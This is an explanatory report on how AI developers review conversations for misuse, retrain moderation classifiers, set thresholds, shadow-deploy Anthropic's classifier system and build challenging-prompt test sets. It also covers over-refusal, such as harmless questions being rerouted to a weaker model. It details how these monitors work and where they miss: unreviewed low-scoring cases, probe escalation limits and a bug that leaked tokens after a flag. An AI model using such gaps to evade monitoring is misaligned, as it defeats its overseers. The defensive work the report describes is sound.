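| A fault in 1% of conversations | 3 | By chance only | By chance only |
| A new spam network with 2,000 conversations a day | 0.06 | By chance only | 10, read together |
| Grave misuse, with 20 cases a day | 0.0006 | 12 | By chance only |

The random sample is the only share that gives a fair estimate of how common a problem is across all traffic. Reading it reveals common faults within a day and rarer ones within a month, by which time the team will have read 9,000 conversations. At the rate Sharma and colleagues found, about seven of these would show severe potential for false beliefs. If the team found no cases of some other pattern, it could be about 95% confident that the true rate was below 0.033% (three divided by 9,000), which could still mean more than 3,000 cases a day. The random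 sample would include one of the 20 daily cases of grave misuse about once every four and a half years.

Reviewers find many more of those cases with the high-severity share. Suppose the classifiers flag 5,000 conversations a day for the gravest harms, including 16 of the 20 true cases. If reviewers picked 500 of the flags at random, they would find one or two true cases. If they read the 500 highest-scoring flags instead, they would find 12, assuming the scores are good enough to put three-quarters of the flagged true cases in that group. Even if they read every flag, they would miss the four cases that the classifiers did not flag.

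With the last 200 reviews, the team can read ten conversations from each of 20 new clusters. If 30% of a cluster is harmful, ten conversations have about a 97% chance of including a harmful one. If only 5% is harmful, the chance falls to about 40%. Reading ten similar requests side by side helps reviewers catch the spam network, because a reviewer who saw just one in the random sample would probably think it harmless. These reviews won't find a lone attacker, or new abuse inside an old and mostly harmless cluster. The team also has to match each day's clusters with earlier ones, because regrouping can split an old topic and make it look new.

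In this example, moving the 300 daily random reviews to the gravest harms would find about one more case every four days, assuming the four true cases among the 4,500 unread flags are spread evenly. The team would lose its only fair estimate of how common each problem is, and its reviews would increasingly reflect what its classifiers can already detect. During an election or a launch, the team could instead move 100 of the random reviews to new clusters. A month of the remaining 200 reviews a day could still rule out patterns more common than about 0.05%.

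## Retraining a misuse classifier on real traffic

Reviewers label the conversations they read, and a team can use those labels to retrain its classifiers. The fullest published account of this work is still Markov and colleagues' description of OpenAI's 2022 moderation system. Their classifier was a small GPT model with a separate output for each of eight categories: sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm, harassment, and the most severe forms of the first three. The language models of that time are long out of date, but a team could follow the same steps for newer kinds of misuse.

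### The cycle OpenAI used in 2022

1. The team drew a large random sample of production traffic and masked personal details.
2. The latest version of the classifier scored every item for each category.
3. The team chose items to label by three routes. It picked some at random from the whole sample, some at random from those that scored above a threshold, and some because their scores were closest to 0.5.
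4. It pooled these items and reweighted them for variety.
5. People labelled them.
6. The team trained a new version of the classifier on the enlarged set and started again.

This is active learning, because the current classifier's scores help determine what people label next. High-scoring items include most of the true cases that the classifier can already recognise, along with its false positives. The classifier is least certain about items near 0.5, so labelling those helps most to locate the boundary. The random items keep part of the training data similar to ordinary traffic. They are also the only likely way to find a harmful item that the classifier has confidently scored as harmless.

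Even so, random picks rarely turn up such a mistake in a rare category. If a third of each round's 2,000 labels go to random picks and 0.03% of traffic is threatening hate, the team should expect about one case every five rounds. The classifier may already have scored that case correctly.

The team used metadata attached to each item to reweight the sample, making each group's sampling weight proportional to the square root of its size. If one application supplied 10,000 candidates and another supplied 100, the smaller one would make up about 1% of a plain random selection. The square roots are 100 and 10, so reweighting would raise its share to about 9%. This stops one large customer's traffic from dominating the training data, but the labelled set no longer reflects how common each harm is. A team that wants to estimate base rates has to keep its random picks separate.

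Markov and colleagues changed the mix of routes as traffic shifted and different categories needed work. They did not try diversity sampling, which selects texts that differ from one another, because it would have taken too much computing power.

### How many more harmful examples it found

To test active learning, the team ran the same training procedure twice, once choosing examples by its three routes and once choosing them only at random. Each run began with 6,000 labelled examples from public data and lasted three rounds. In each round, the team trained a classifier, used it to score 500,000 production items, chose about 2,000 of them to label, and added those to the training set.

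About 40% of the items that active learning selected belonged to at least one harmful category, compared with 3.4% of randomly selected items. The table converts the published percentages into the number of examples a team would expect from 2,000 labels.

| Category | Share of random picks | Share of chosen picks | Examples per 2,000 random labels | Examples per 2,000 chosen labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
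| Sexual content | 1.49% | 25.53% | 30 | 511 |
| Harassment | 0.55% | 6.41% | 11 | 128 |
| Extremely graphic violence | 0.25% | 4.27% | 5 | 85 |
| Self-harm | 0.09% | 1.85% | 1.8 | 37 |
| Threatening hate | 0.03% | 0.67% | 0.6 | 13 |

At these rates, collecting 100 examples of threatening hate would take about 15,000 labels with active learning and 333,000 with random selection. The paper gives the ratio between the two methods as 22, but this is very uncertain because the rate for random selection is based on only about two prompts. With OpenAI's other estimate of the base rate, 0.017%, the ratio would be 39.

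Active learning still left most of the rare cases unlabelled. A pool of 500,000 items would contain about 85 cases of threatening hate at the lower base rate and 150 at the higher one, and the team labelled about 13 of them per round. Labelling more items would probably have found more of these cases, but fewer per label as the team moved to lower-scoring items.

The classifier trained with active learning improved more in every category, and the paper reports gains of up to tenfold for rare ones. Both runs used the same validation set of about 5,500 production samples. A random sample of that size would have included only one or two cases of threatening hate, too few for a meaningful score, so the team probably added harmful examples. The comparison between the two methods would still be fair, but precision would look higher than it would be on live traffic.

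### What real, invented and unlabelled examples added

OpenAI also tried adding unlabelled production traffic in the experiment described earlier, which compared public, synthetic and production data. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve (1 is a perfect score) for five categories.

| Category | Public data | Public data and unlabelled traffic | Public and synthetic data | Public and synthetic data and labelled traffic |
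|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.698 | 0.730 | 0.726 | 0.943 |
| Hate | 0.417 | 0.491 | 0.551 | 0.843 |
| Violence | 0.490 | 0.529 | 0.532 | 0.640 |
| Harassment | 0.258 | 0.369 | 0.326 | 0.453 |
| Self-harm | 0.063 | 0.281 | 0.086 | 0.621 |

The synthetic examples helped most with hate, where the team had designed them to correct a known error. An early version of the classifier had confidently labelled the phrase "black women" as hateful, so the team wrote templates such as "[subject] is selfish" and filled in either a group of people or an object, such as a black blanket. To label these pairs correctly, the classifier had to learn that neither a group's name nor a negative word is hateful by itself.

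Training on more synthetic text made the classifier worse, probably because many of the labels were wrong. The team generated a set twice the size of its labelled training data and labelled each text according to its prompt, so any text generated from a request for harmful content counted as harmful. A smaller effort worked better for categories still short of examples after several rounds. The team gave a language model a few real cases, asked for similar ones, and had people label the results.

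OpenAI also used invented text to start the cycle when it had almost no examples. For self-harm, it gave GPT-3 templates that specified the narrator, the type of text, when the act happened and a word to include, and varied these details at random. These texts were enough to train a first classifier and teach people how to label.

Unlabelled traffic can also improve a classifier. OpenAI used domain adversarial training, in which a second component is trained to distinguish public text from production text using the classifier's internal representation. Training adjusts that representation to make the distinction difficult, so the classifier relies less on features peculiar to public data. With 100,000 unlabelled production items and no additional labels, the technique raised the self-harm score from 0.063 to 0.281. Once the team had 60,000 labelled production items, it raised that score only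 from 0.621 to 0.632 and lowered the score for hate from 0.843 to 0.818. The technique is therefore most useful early on, or where a company may train on traffic but can show little of it to labellers.

The classifier still scored only 0.453 on harassment after training on real examples, and OpenAI left that category out of its public moderation service while it worked on improvements.

### Keeping the labels right

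A classifier trained on inconsistent labels learns the inconsistency. Markov and colleagues split their categories into narrow subcategories partly to reduce disagreement among annotators. Under hate, for example, they separated neutral references to a group, hate speech quoted for comment, derogatory stereotypes, and threats or calls for violence. They also held regular calibration sessions to discuss borderline examples and cases where outside annotators disagreed with OpenAI's auditors. After each session, they added clearer definitions and more examples to the labeling instructions.

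The team then checked whether annotators were following the instructions. Simple agreement with an auditor is a poor measure when harm is rare. An annotator who marked every item safe would agree with the auditor on 99.97% of random items for threatening hate, while missing every case. For each category, auditors instead checked ten items that annotators had labelled harmful, to find harmless ones, and ten that the classifier had rated more than 50% likely to be harmful, to find cases the annotators had missed.

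Suppose an auditor confirms eight of the first ten items and judges six of the second ten harmful, but the annotator had marked only four of those six. The annotator then has 12 correct detections, two false positives and two false negatives, so precision, recall and F1 are all about 86%. With only 20 items, one changed judgement would move the score by several points, so a team needs several audits to compare annotators fairly. The audit also misses any harmful item that both the annotator and the classifier considered safe.

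To find mistakes already in the training data, the team split the data in half, trained a classifier on each half, and used each one to score the other half. The team then flagged every item whose score contradicted its label and audited a random sample of the flagged items. If more than 30% of the sampled labels were wrong, people relabelled all the flagged items. This method works well for scattered errors, but it would miss errors caused by annotators misunderstanding the same rule throughout the data, because both classifiers would have learned that misunderstanding.

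Active learning selects items the classifier is uncertain about, and careful people may also disagree about many of them. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) labelled 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky under its moderation rules. Two researchers labelled each post independently, and their agreement was 0.81 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When two of the researchers judged which of two AI models had made the better decision on posts where the models disagreed, their agreement was only 0.27. The tasks are not identical, but the drop suggests that a single label for an item the classifier scores near 0.5 may record one annotator's opinion.

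Labelling this material also affects the people who do it. OpenAI's data suppliers had counsellors vet annotators beforehand, gave them access to mental health support and let them withdraw at any time.

### Retraining every day at Google

OpenAI tested three rounds of retraining. *Democratizing ML for Enterprise Security* (Momeni, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a longer test in computer security, using a Google system that searches for attacks among the commands run on company machines. One of its classifiers looks for reverse shells, commands that make a machine connect to an attacker and hand over control.

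The logs hold about 250 billion events a day. A deliberately loose text-matching rule reduces these to about 70,000 possible reverse shells, and the classifier reduces those to about five. After the system removes duplicates, investigators receive about one ticket every two days. Their verdicts become training labels for the classifier, which the system retrains daily.

An investigator's label starts with the same weight as a synthetic training example, and that weight falls linearly to zero over 180 days. This helps the classifier follow changes in the network. But if attackers abandon a technique for six months and then return to it, the real examples of that technique will no longer count, so the classifier will have to rely on the original synthetic ones, whose weight does not decay.

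The researchers measured the effect of retraining by comparing a fixed classifier with one that had started from the same data and learned from daily labels for 180 days. They ran both on a year's worth of distinct commands and continued to retrain the second one each day.

| | Fixed classifier | Classifier retrained daily |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks found | 43 | 53 |
| False alarms | 107 | 30 |
| Precision | 29% | 64% |

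The retrained classifier found all 43 attacks that the fixed one found, plus ten more. The fixed classifier raised 107 false alarms and the retrained one raised 30, with 21 in common. Retraining therefore reduced false alarms without increasing missed attacks, at least among the attacks that Google knew about. The comparison cannot show how many attacks both classifiers missed.

The labels were also imperfect. If an investigator escalated a ticket because of something else on the machine, the system would record a harmless command as an attack. Retraining helped despite these errors.

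Google's investigators read only the highest-scoring events, whereas OpenAI's annotators also saw random and borderline ones. Momeni and colleagues argue that attacks are so rare that even the high-scoring cases remain useful for training the classifier. Reviewing only those cases saves investigators' time, but it leads to selective labelling, in which a team learns the true label only for cases that an earlier system chose for review. An attack with a low score never reaches an investigator, so retraining cannot directly correct that mistake. A safety team that retrains only on flagged conversations would have the same problem.

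Synthetic data also performed much better here than in OpenAI's experiment. A classifier trained on 20,000 synthetic commands, which took about 20 minutes to generate, achieved an F1 score of 0.95 on commands from a year of real tickets. One trained on examples that an expert spent several days collecting scored 0.88. The expert's set contained only 70 attacks and 3,500 harmless commands, so size may explain part of the gap. Realistic reverse shells are easier to invent than realistic conversations because they have to follow the syntax of a limited number of tools. Google also used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a far more capable generator than GPT-3.

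Google also tracked the live precision of four detectors from September 2023 to May 2025 and found that it generally improved. Each measurement used the latest 100 tickets, which would span about seven months for the reverse shell detector. The data don't include a classifier that was not retrained for comparison, so changes other than retraining may have contributed to the improvement.

### Rewriting the policy instead

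Retraining is slow when the rules change, because people first have to find and label new examples. As an alternative, OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presented two downloadable models that take a written policy and a piece of content, reason about how the policy applies, and then give a verdict. An ordinary classifier has to learn the policy from labelled examples.

With such a model, a gaming forum could write a rule against discussing cheats and start testing it the same day. If the model flagged complaints about cheating as well as instructions for it, the forum could add an exception. In March 2026, OpenAI released ready-made policies on teenage safety for developers to use in the same way (*Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens*, 2026).

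OpenAI internally uses a related model, Safety Reasoner. When the company launches a product, it often begins with strict policies and adjusts them as it learns about the risks in production. OpenAI says these updates take less time than retraining a classifier, though it does not say how much less. The approach still depends on labels, because OpenAI trained Safety Reasoner by rewarding it for matching the judgements of human experts. A team also needs labelled conversations to check whether rewording a policy has improved the results.

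OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) tested the models on several policies at once. The larger model judged every policy correctly on 46.3% of items, the smaller on 43.6% and Safety Reasoner on 52.2%. These scores look low partly because one mistake on any policy makes the whole answer wrong. For example, a model that judged each of five policies correctly 86% of the time would get all five right only about 47% of the time, assuming independent errors.

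OpenAI also found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labels can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard. Its 2022 experiment used 60,000 production items, which would be enough by that standard. OpenAI recommends training a dedicated classifier for more complex risks when the added accuracy justifies the effort. It recommends a model that reads the policy, such as gpt-oss-safeguard, when examples are scarce, the harm is changing, or speed matters less.

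Reasoning takes a lot of computing power, as much as 16% of OpenAI's total in some launches. To limit this in areas such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI first runs small, fast classifiers to find relevant content and sends only that to Safety Reasoner. Suppose the reasoning model needs 100 times as much computation per conversation as the small classifier. Running it on the 1% of conversations that the small classifier passes on would double the computation needed for the small classifier alone, while running it on every conversation would take 100 times as much.

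The small classifier then limits what the whole system can catch. If it passes on 95% of harmful conversations and the reasoning model recognises 90% of those, overall recall is about 86%. Rewriting the policy cannot recover the 5% that the reasoning model never receives, so a team that uses both models still has to retrain the small classifier on its traffic.

### Faster policy readers and how they do on real posts

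Several 2026 designs try to keep the written policy while using less reasoning. *LPG* (2026) compresses the reasoning. It reports that models that write out their reasoning run more than ten times slower, which is too slow for real-time moderation. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) describes a small model that lets the developer switch reasoning on or off. The model in *AdaGuard* (2026) determines for each policy whether it needs to reason.

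*Shieldstral* (Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that takes a question, such as whether a text promotes violence, and outputs a single yes-or-no score without any written reasoning. The model has about 3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model, while the smaller version of gpt-oss-safeguard has 20 billion. Both had an average F1 score of 84.9% across a range of public text benchmarks. On policies written to differ from Shieldstral's training categories, Shieldstral scored 91.3% and gpt-oss-safeguard scored 94.1%.

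Shieldstral was trained on about 54 million public and generated examples. An early version trained only on public text caught 46% of violations of unfamiliar policies. Adding generated pairs, in which the same text broke one rule but not a closely related one, raised recall to 95% but lowered precision from 91% to 76%. The final model combined several versions and had 92% precision and about 86% recall. But language models also wrote the test examples, so these scores may not carry over to what users send.

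Majumdar and colleagues tested Shieldstral on the Bluesky posts and found a much larger problem with false positives. The researchers judged 2.7% of 1,000 random posts to be harmful, but Shieldstral flagged 34%. It caught 96% of the harmful posts, but only 7% of the posts it flagged were harmful. A general-purpose Mistral model tested for comparison flagged 10% of the posts, and 22% of those were harmful. Shieldstral's ability to read any policy did not make it accurate on ordinary traffic. However, a stricter threshold might reduce the false positives, and public posts with images differ from conversations with an AI model.

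General-purpose models did better when they had detailed instructions. With Bluesky's full policy, Gemini 3.5 had 55% precision and 67% recall on the random posts, while Bluesky's own system had 100% precision but only 12% recall. The sample contained only about 27 harmful posts, so Gemini caught roughly 18 of them and Bluesky's system roughly three. Across the models, adding detailed rules and exceptions to short category descriptions roughly halved the share of posts flagged. A team can draw such exceptions from the false positives it finds in its traffic.

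Past decisions can also be used as examples in the prompt, without retraining. Majumdar and colleagues replaced the detailed rules with ten typical examples of each violation. Gemini 3.5 scored almost the same, with an F1 of 0.59 using examples and 0.60 using rules, but the examples made it cost 2.7 times as much. An open model, Gemma 4, ran about 6.5 times slower with examples, partly because they included images. Using the past violations most similar to each new post as examples made results worse, because the models flagged too many posts. Those examples were all violations, so a harmless post would often have appeared beside harmful ones that resembled it.

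A team can change both the policy and the classifier, as Anthropic did with Fable 5's biology safeguards. Rewriting the policy is the quicker way to correct a misplaced boundary. Retraining on labelled traffic is more useful when the policy is clear but the classifier fails to recognise how people phrase their requests.

### What companies disclose about training on users' conversations

Anthropic may use flagged conversations even from users who have opted out of ordinary training. Anthropic's *How do you use personal data in model training?* lists flagged conversations separately from those that users have chosen to share, and Anthropic says elsewhere that it may use them to train models for its Safeguards team.

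Anthropic could use all three of OpenAI's 2022 methods to choose conversations from users who allow training. Retraining may therefore correct more missed cases among these users than among those who refuse.

According to Markov and colleagues, OpenAI obtained consent from every customer whose data it used to train its 2022 moderation system, and customers could opt out. In 2026, OpenAI described using failures it observed in long-running agents to build difficult evaluations. It found that improving on those evaluations made the agents behave more safely in production. That work concerned the agents' own behaviour, and OpenAI gave no figures comparable to those in the moderation paper.

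These disclosures explain what the companies may do with conversations, but not how many they label or how much the labels improve detection. The 85% fall in Fable 5's biology fallbacks combines the effects of retraining and the new rules, so it doesn't show how much retraining contributed.

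## Setting the threshold and trialling the new classifier silently

A retrained classifier gives each exchange a score, and the team must choose a threshold, the score at which the system acts. A lower threshold catches more harm but also blocks more innocent users. Before the classifier blocks anyone, the team can run it in shadow deployment, which means scoring live traffic and recording the decisions without acting on them.

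Anthropic has published the results of one such trial in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026). The paper describes a system that stops Claude from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

### Choosing a threshold on harmless conversations

A team can choose a threshold by scoring conversations that are nearly all harmless and setting the threshold so that only a chosen share scores above it. Cunningham and colleagues used WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, and aimed to refuse 0.1% of it. At that rate, 100 conversations in a set of 100,000 would score above the threshold. A set of 5,000 would be too small because only five would score above it, so one or two odd conversations could move the threshold noticeably.

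This method limits mistaken refusals but doesn't measure how much harm the classifier catches. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) considered both when setting thresholds for Anthropic's earlier system. The system had one classifier for prompts and another for replies, and they tried many pairs of thresholds. They kept the pairs that added at most 0.5 percentage points of false positives on WildChat's multi-turn conversations and met looser limits on two other sets, then chose the pair that caught the most attacks.

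In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained classifiers to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They combined both kinds of mistake in one formula, which gave the false positive rate on ordinary prompts ten times the weight of the miss rate on attacks. Because attacks are rare, a single missed attack still counts for more than a single false positive. If one prompt in 10,000 were an attack, one missed attack would count as much as about 1,000 false positives.

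A threshold that suits one kind of text may fail on another. Kramár and colleagues chose their thresholds on short prompts, then tested the classifiers on harmless prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). One classifier flagged 1.1% of harmless short prompts but 82% of the long ones. Another flagged almost no harmless long prompts but missed 88% of the attacks in long prompts.

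An overall rate can also hide the fact that most of the mistakes affect one group of users. Sharma, Tong and colleagues found that their classifiers increased refusals more noticeably on chemistry questions. Suppose a classifier wrongly refuses 5,000 of 10 million exchanges, all of them among 100,000 exchanges about chemistry. The overall rate is 0.05%, but the rate for chemistry is 5%. A team can guard against this by setting a separate limit for each sensitive subject.

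### A cheap probe and a costlier classifier

Like OpenAI's pairing of small classifiers with Safety Reasoner, Anthropic's newer system runs a very cheap check on everything and a costlier one on a small share:

1. As Claude processes text, it produces internal activations, which are long lists of numbers. A probe multiplies these numbers by learned weights to calculate a harm score at each token. The system averages recent scores so that one odd word does not trigger it.
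2. If the averaged score passes a threshold, the system escalates the exchange to a second classifier, a version of the small model Claude Haiku 4.5. This classifier reads the reply together with the prompt.
3. The system adds the two raw scores, giving the probe's a weight of 0.55 and the classifier's a weight of 0.45. It refuses the exchange if the total is too high.

Suppose the final threshold is zero, the probe's score is 2 and the classifier's is −3. The total is 0.55 × 2 − 0.45 × 3 = −0.25, so Claude's reply continues. If the classifier's score were −1, the total would be 0.65 and the system would stop the reply. Combining the scores helps because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes.

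Since escalation does not interrupt the user, the probe can have a much looser threshold than a classifier that refuses requests. The probe also takes almost no extra compute, because Claude has already computed the activations. An earlier two-stage version used a small language model as the first check. That model ran on all traffic, used about a third as much compute as the second classifier, and escalated about 10% of exchanges. If the second classifier uses one unit of compute per exchange, the earlier version used an average of about 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units. The probe escalates only 5.5% of exchanges, so the average falls to about 0.055 units, which accounts for the roughly eightfold reduction that Cunningham and colleagues report.

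In Google's two-stage design, the probe classifies the clearest cases as harmful or harmless and only the uncertain ones go to a language model. When Kramár and colleagues sent about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the weighted error was lower than with the probe or Flash alone, though the uncertainty in this result was wide. By contrast, Anthropic's system refuses an exchange only after the second classifier has checked it.

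### The month-long shadow run

Anthropic ran its system in shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the full system flagged 0.05% for refusal, or about one exchange for every 110 escalated.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* compares this rate with the 0.38% published for the 2025 system and calls it an 87% drop. Per 10 million exchanges, refusals would fall from 38,000 to 5,000. But the two figures measure different things. The 0.38% was the increase in refusals when Sharma, Tong and colleagues added chemical-weapons classifiers to an older Claude model. In their sample of 5,000 conversations, that was about 19 more refusals, which Anthropic said was not statistically significant. A similar system with rules covering all four kinds of weapon had a false positive rate of about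 1.74%.

Cunningham and colleagues also measured their own version of the older design, which refused only 0.073% of production traffic. The table compares it with its three successors.

| System | Relative computing cost | Production traffic refused | Refusals per 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 7,300 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 0.038% | 3,800 |
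| Small classifier, then larger classifier | 27.8 | 0.036% | 3,600 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 5,000 |

By this comparison, the new system reduced refusals by about a third. It refused more than either intermediate design, but it was much cheaper and resisted deliberate attacks better. Even these rates are not perfectly comparable, because the systems protected different Claude models. The paper is also inconsistent about when the rates were measured. According to the main text, the 0.05% comes from the month-long shadow run, but according to an appendix, all four rates come from the first week after deployment.

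### How well WildChat predicted live traffic

Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds for the separate classifiers and the single exchange classifier to refuse 0.1% of WildChat. At that rate, they would each refuse 10,000 of 10 million production exchanges. At the rates measured in production, the separate classifiers would refuse 7,300 and the exchange classifier 3,800. WildChat therefore gave a rough estimate of the live rate, but the error differed too much between the two systems for a single correction to fix both.

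The live rates were lower than the target, which was good for users. But if Anthropic was willing to refuse 0.1% of live traffic, it could have lowered the thresholds and perhaps caught more attacks. On a service used mainly by chemists, the live rates might have been higher than the target.

Public data is still useful for choosing a first threshold and comparing classifiers on the same conversations. The team can then adjust the threshold using the shadow run. If the system records every score, the team can calculate how many exchanges the system would have refused at any other threshold. The team could choose a threshold using the first two weeks of data and check it on the last two.

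This is harder in a two-stage system, because the second classifier scores only the exchanges that the probe escalates. To find out what a looser probe threshold would do, the team also has to send the second classifier a random sample of the exchanges that the probe did not escalate.

### Labelling a sample of the decisions

The paper defines the 0.05% as the share of all queries refused, although Anthropic's announcement describes it as a refusal rate on harmless queries. It is therefore a flag rate, which includes correct refusals as well as mistaken ones. People have to label some of the flagged exchanges to tell the two apart.

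If reviewers label a random 400 of the 5,000 flags and judge 120 harmful, the estimated precision is 30%, give or take about 4.5 percentage points. Roughly 3,500 of the flags would be mistaken refusals if the classifier were live. Reviewers should also label a sample of exchanges on which the old and new classifiers disagree. If the old classifier blocks an exchange that the new one would allow, the new one may have corrected a false positive or missed real harm.

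Labelling flagged exchanges does not measure the harm that the system did not flag. In this example, the system escalated and then allowed 545,000 exchanges. If people label 1,000 of these and find two harmful ones, the best estimate is about 1,090 missed cases, but the true number could plausibly be from about 130 to 3,900. The system never escalated the other 9.45 million exchanges. Even if people label 3,000 of them and find no harm, as many as 9,450 of the 9.45 million could still be harmful.

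A team therefore needs deliberate attacks to find what its classifier misses. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking Anthropic's system and found one high-risk vulnerability, but no method that worked on all eight target questions.

### How users respond to a block

A shadow run also cannot show how people behave once the system starts blocking them. A student might reword a question or give up, while an attacker might keep trying variants until one works. The live refusal rate could be higher than the shadow rate because blocked users try again, or lower because a block may end a conversation that would have produced several more flags in the shadow run.

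Anthropic had to weigh this problem when it released Claude Fable 5. Some of the model's safeguards originally acted without telling the user. In a June 2026 blog post, the developer Simon Willison quotes Anthropic's explanation that visible safeguards take longer to get right because people can probe them, and also records the company's apology. Anthropic then made these safeguards visible so that users would know when one had acted.

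A shadow run also does not test the mechanism that stops a reply. When Sharma, Tong and colleagues paid outsiders to attack an early version of their system, a software error let participants receive up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged a reply. A shadow run could have recorded those flags correctly without revealing the error.

### Releasing in stages and keeping a way back

The team can limit these risks by first letting the classifier block exchanges in only a small share of traffic. Suppose a service handles 10 million exchanges a day and the team starts by applying the classifier to 1% of them. At a refusal rate of 0.05%, the team should expect about 50 refusals a day, and chance alone would rarely push the number above 70. The team can decide in advance to halt the release if there are 100 refusals in a day or a run of complaints from one profession.

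It should choose the 1% by account. If it chose individual exchanges at random, a blocked user could repeat the request and probably reach the old classifier. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes another way to stage a release by account. A new restriction meant to prevent distillation applied first to API accounts created on or after the release date. It will extend to existing accounts with future models, which gives developers time to adapt their software. New accounts may differ from old ones, though, so the second stage could cause problems that the first did not.

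The old classifier should stay ready so the team can restore it quickly. Any switch that turns safeguards off also needs monitoring. During the eleven-month gap in Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers, a setting meant only for internal use disabled both blocking and logging, according to The Next Web. Without logs, a team may assume that a switched-off classifier is running but finding little to flag. The team can detect the problem by comparing the number of exchanges each product handles with the number its classifier scores.

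Sending flagged requests to a weaker model, as Anthropic does with Fable 5, makes mistaken flags less disruptive and a lower threshold easier to accept. Anthropic blocks some harmless and low-risk requests as a precaution. It calls these requests a "safety margin", and made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. Soon after the launch, the question "What is protein?" triggered a switch to a weaker model, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. The same question later got a normal answer.

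### Rates published later in 2026

At launch, Fable 5 switched to a weaker model in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, according to the trade site CMOtech UK. This figure cannot be compared directly with the 0.05% of exchanges refused in the shadow run, because a session can contain many exchanges and the safeguards at launch covered more subjects, including cybersecurity. If every session had 20 exchanges and each exchange was equally likely to trigger a switch, 5% of sessions would correspond to about 0.26% of exchanges.

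False positives did not fall with every update. When Anthropic redeployed Fable 5 with a new classifier, it acknowledged that the classifier flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards intervened about 60% less often per Claude Code session than the previous safeguards on Fable 5. In the same announcement, it described the change as 60% fewer false positives. These are different measures, because part of the fall came from a new rule that lets users search for software vulnerabilities. Some requests that the old safeguards correctly blocked under the old rules are now allowed, which reduces interventions without reducing false positives.

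The 60% figure is a relative reduction, like the earlier 85% cut in biology fallbacks. A fall from 5% of sessions to 2% is a 60% reduction, and so is a fall from 0.05% to 0.02%. Across 10 million sessions, the first would avoid interventions in 300,000 sessions and the second in 3,000.

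## Building a test set from conversations that went wrong

A shadow run tests the safeguards around a model, but a company also needs to know whether the model itself handles harmful requests better than its predecessor. One way to find out is to test it on a challenging-prompts set, a collection of real prompts that earlier models answered badly.

### From a bad reply to a fixed test

OpenAI's published descriptions of its own set leave out many details, but a team could build one as follows:

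1. Collect conversations in which a deployed model broke a policy, using classifier flags, user reports and random reviews. For each one, keep the conversation prefix, which is everything up to and including the user message that led to the bad reply.
2. Have people confirm that the reply broke the policy, and run the prompt again to see how often the model fails on it.
3. Remove personal details.
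4. Remove near-duplicates.
5. Attach a grader for each policy, and check its labels against people's.
6. Fix the prompts, graders and settings, and keep the prompts out of training data.
7. Replace the set when models stop failing on it.

Popular jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals) spread, so the test set may contain many near-duplicates. If 60 of 200 prompts are variants of one jailbreak, a model that learns to refuse it could raise its score by up to 30 percentage points. The team can use embeddings, as Clio does, to find the variants, and keep one or two for each jailbreak.

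The team also has to decide which replies to grade. OpenAI's standard tests grade only the final reply, while its tests using simulated conversations about self-harm and mental health count a failure at any turn. If a model had an independent 5% chance of an unsafe reply at each of ten turns, it would fail 5% of the time by the first measure and about 40% by the second.

The choice affected one of the results in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), a report on the model's testing and safeguards. OpenAI ran GPT-5.5 on conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. GPT-5.5's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, but its replies contained an error only 3% less often because it made more claims per reply.

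### OpenAI's Production Benchmarks

In February 2025, OpenAI tested GPT-4.5 on a standard set of disallowed requests, a harder set, and conversations from WildChat. It chose the 200 WildChat conversations in each category whose last user message scored highest on its moderation classifier. This method selects requests that look harmful, whether or not any model answered them badly.

Newer models did so well on the standard set that the set could no longer measure much progress. OpenAI therefore introduced Production Benchmarks alongside its ChatGPT agent. In the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI described them as more challenging conversations in several languages. They usually run over many turns, unlike those in the standard set.

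OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) explains that the company built this set around cases its existing models did not yet handle well. The main measure, "not_unsafe", is the share of replies with no content that OpenAI's policies disallow. The table shows GPT-5.4's scores alongside the rates Williams and colleagues measured in production after its release.

| Category | not_unsafe score | Unsafe replies per 100,000 on the set | Unsafe replies per 100,000 in production |
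|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 0.790 | 21,000 | 63.4 |
| Graphic violence | 0.831 | 16,900 | 13.7 |
| Sexual content | 0.933 | 6,700 | 110.2 |
| Hate | 0.943 | 5,700 | 39.0 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.966 | 3,400 | 12.3 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 0.971 | 2,900 | 15.9 |
| Self-harm | 0.987 | 1,300 | 3.7 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 1.000 | 0 | 11.4 |
| Extremism | 1.000 | 0 | 4.6 |

OpenAI warns that error rates on the set do not represent average traffic. GPT-5.4 gave harassing replies about 330 times as often on the set as in production. The ratio was over 1,200 for graphic violence and about 60 for sexual content. Sexual content was the most common of these failures in production, but harassment and graphic violence had much worse scores on the set.

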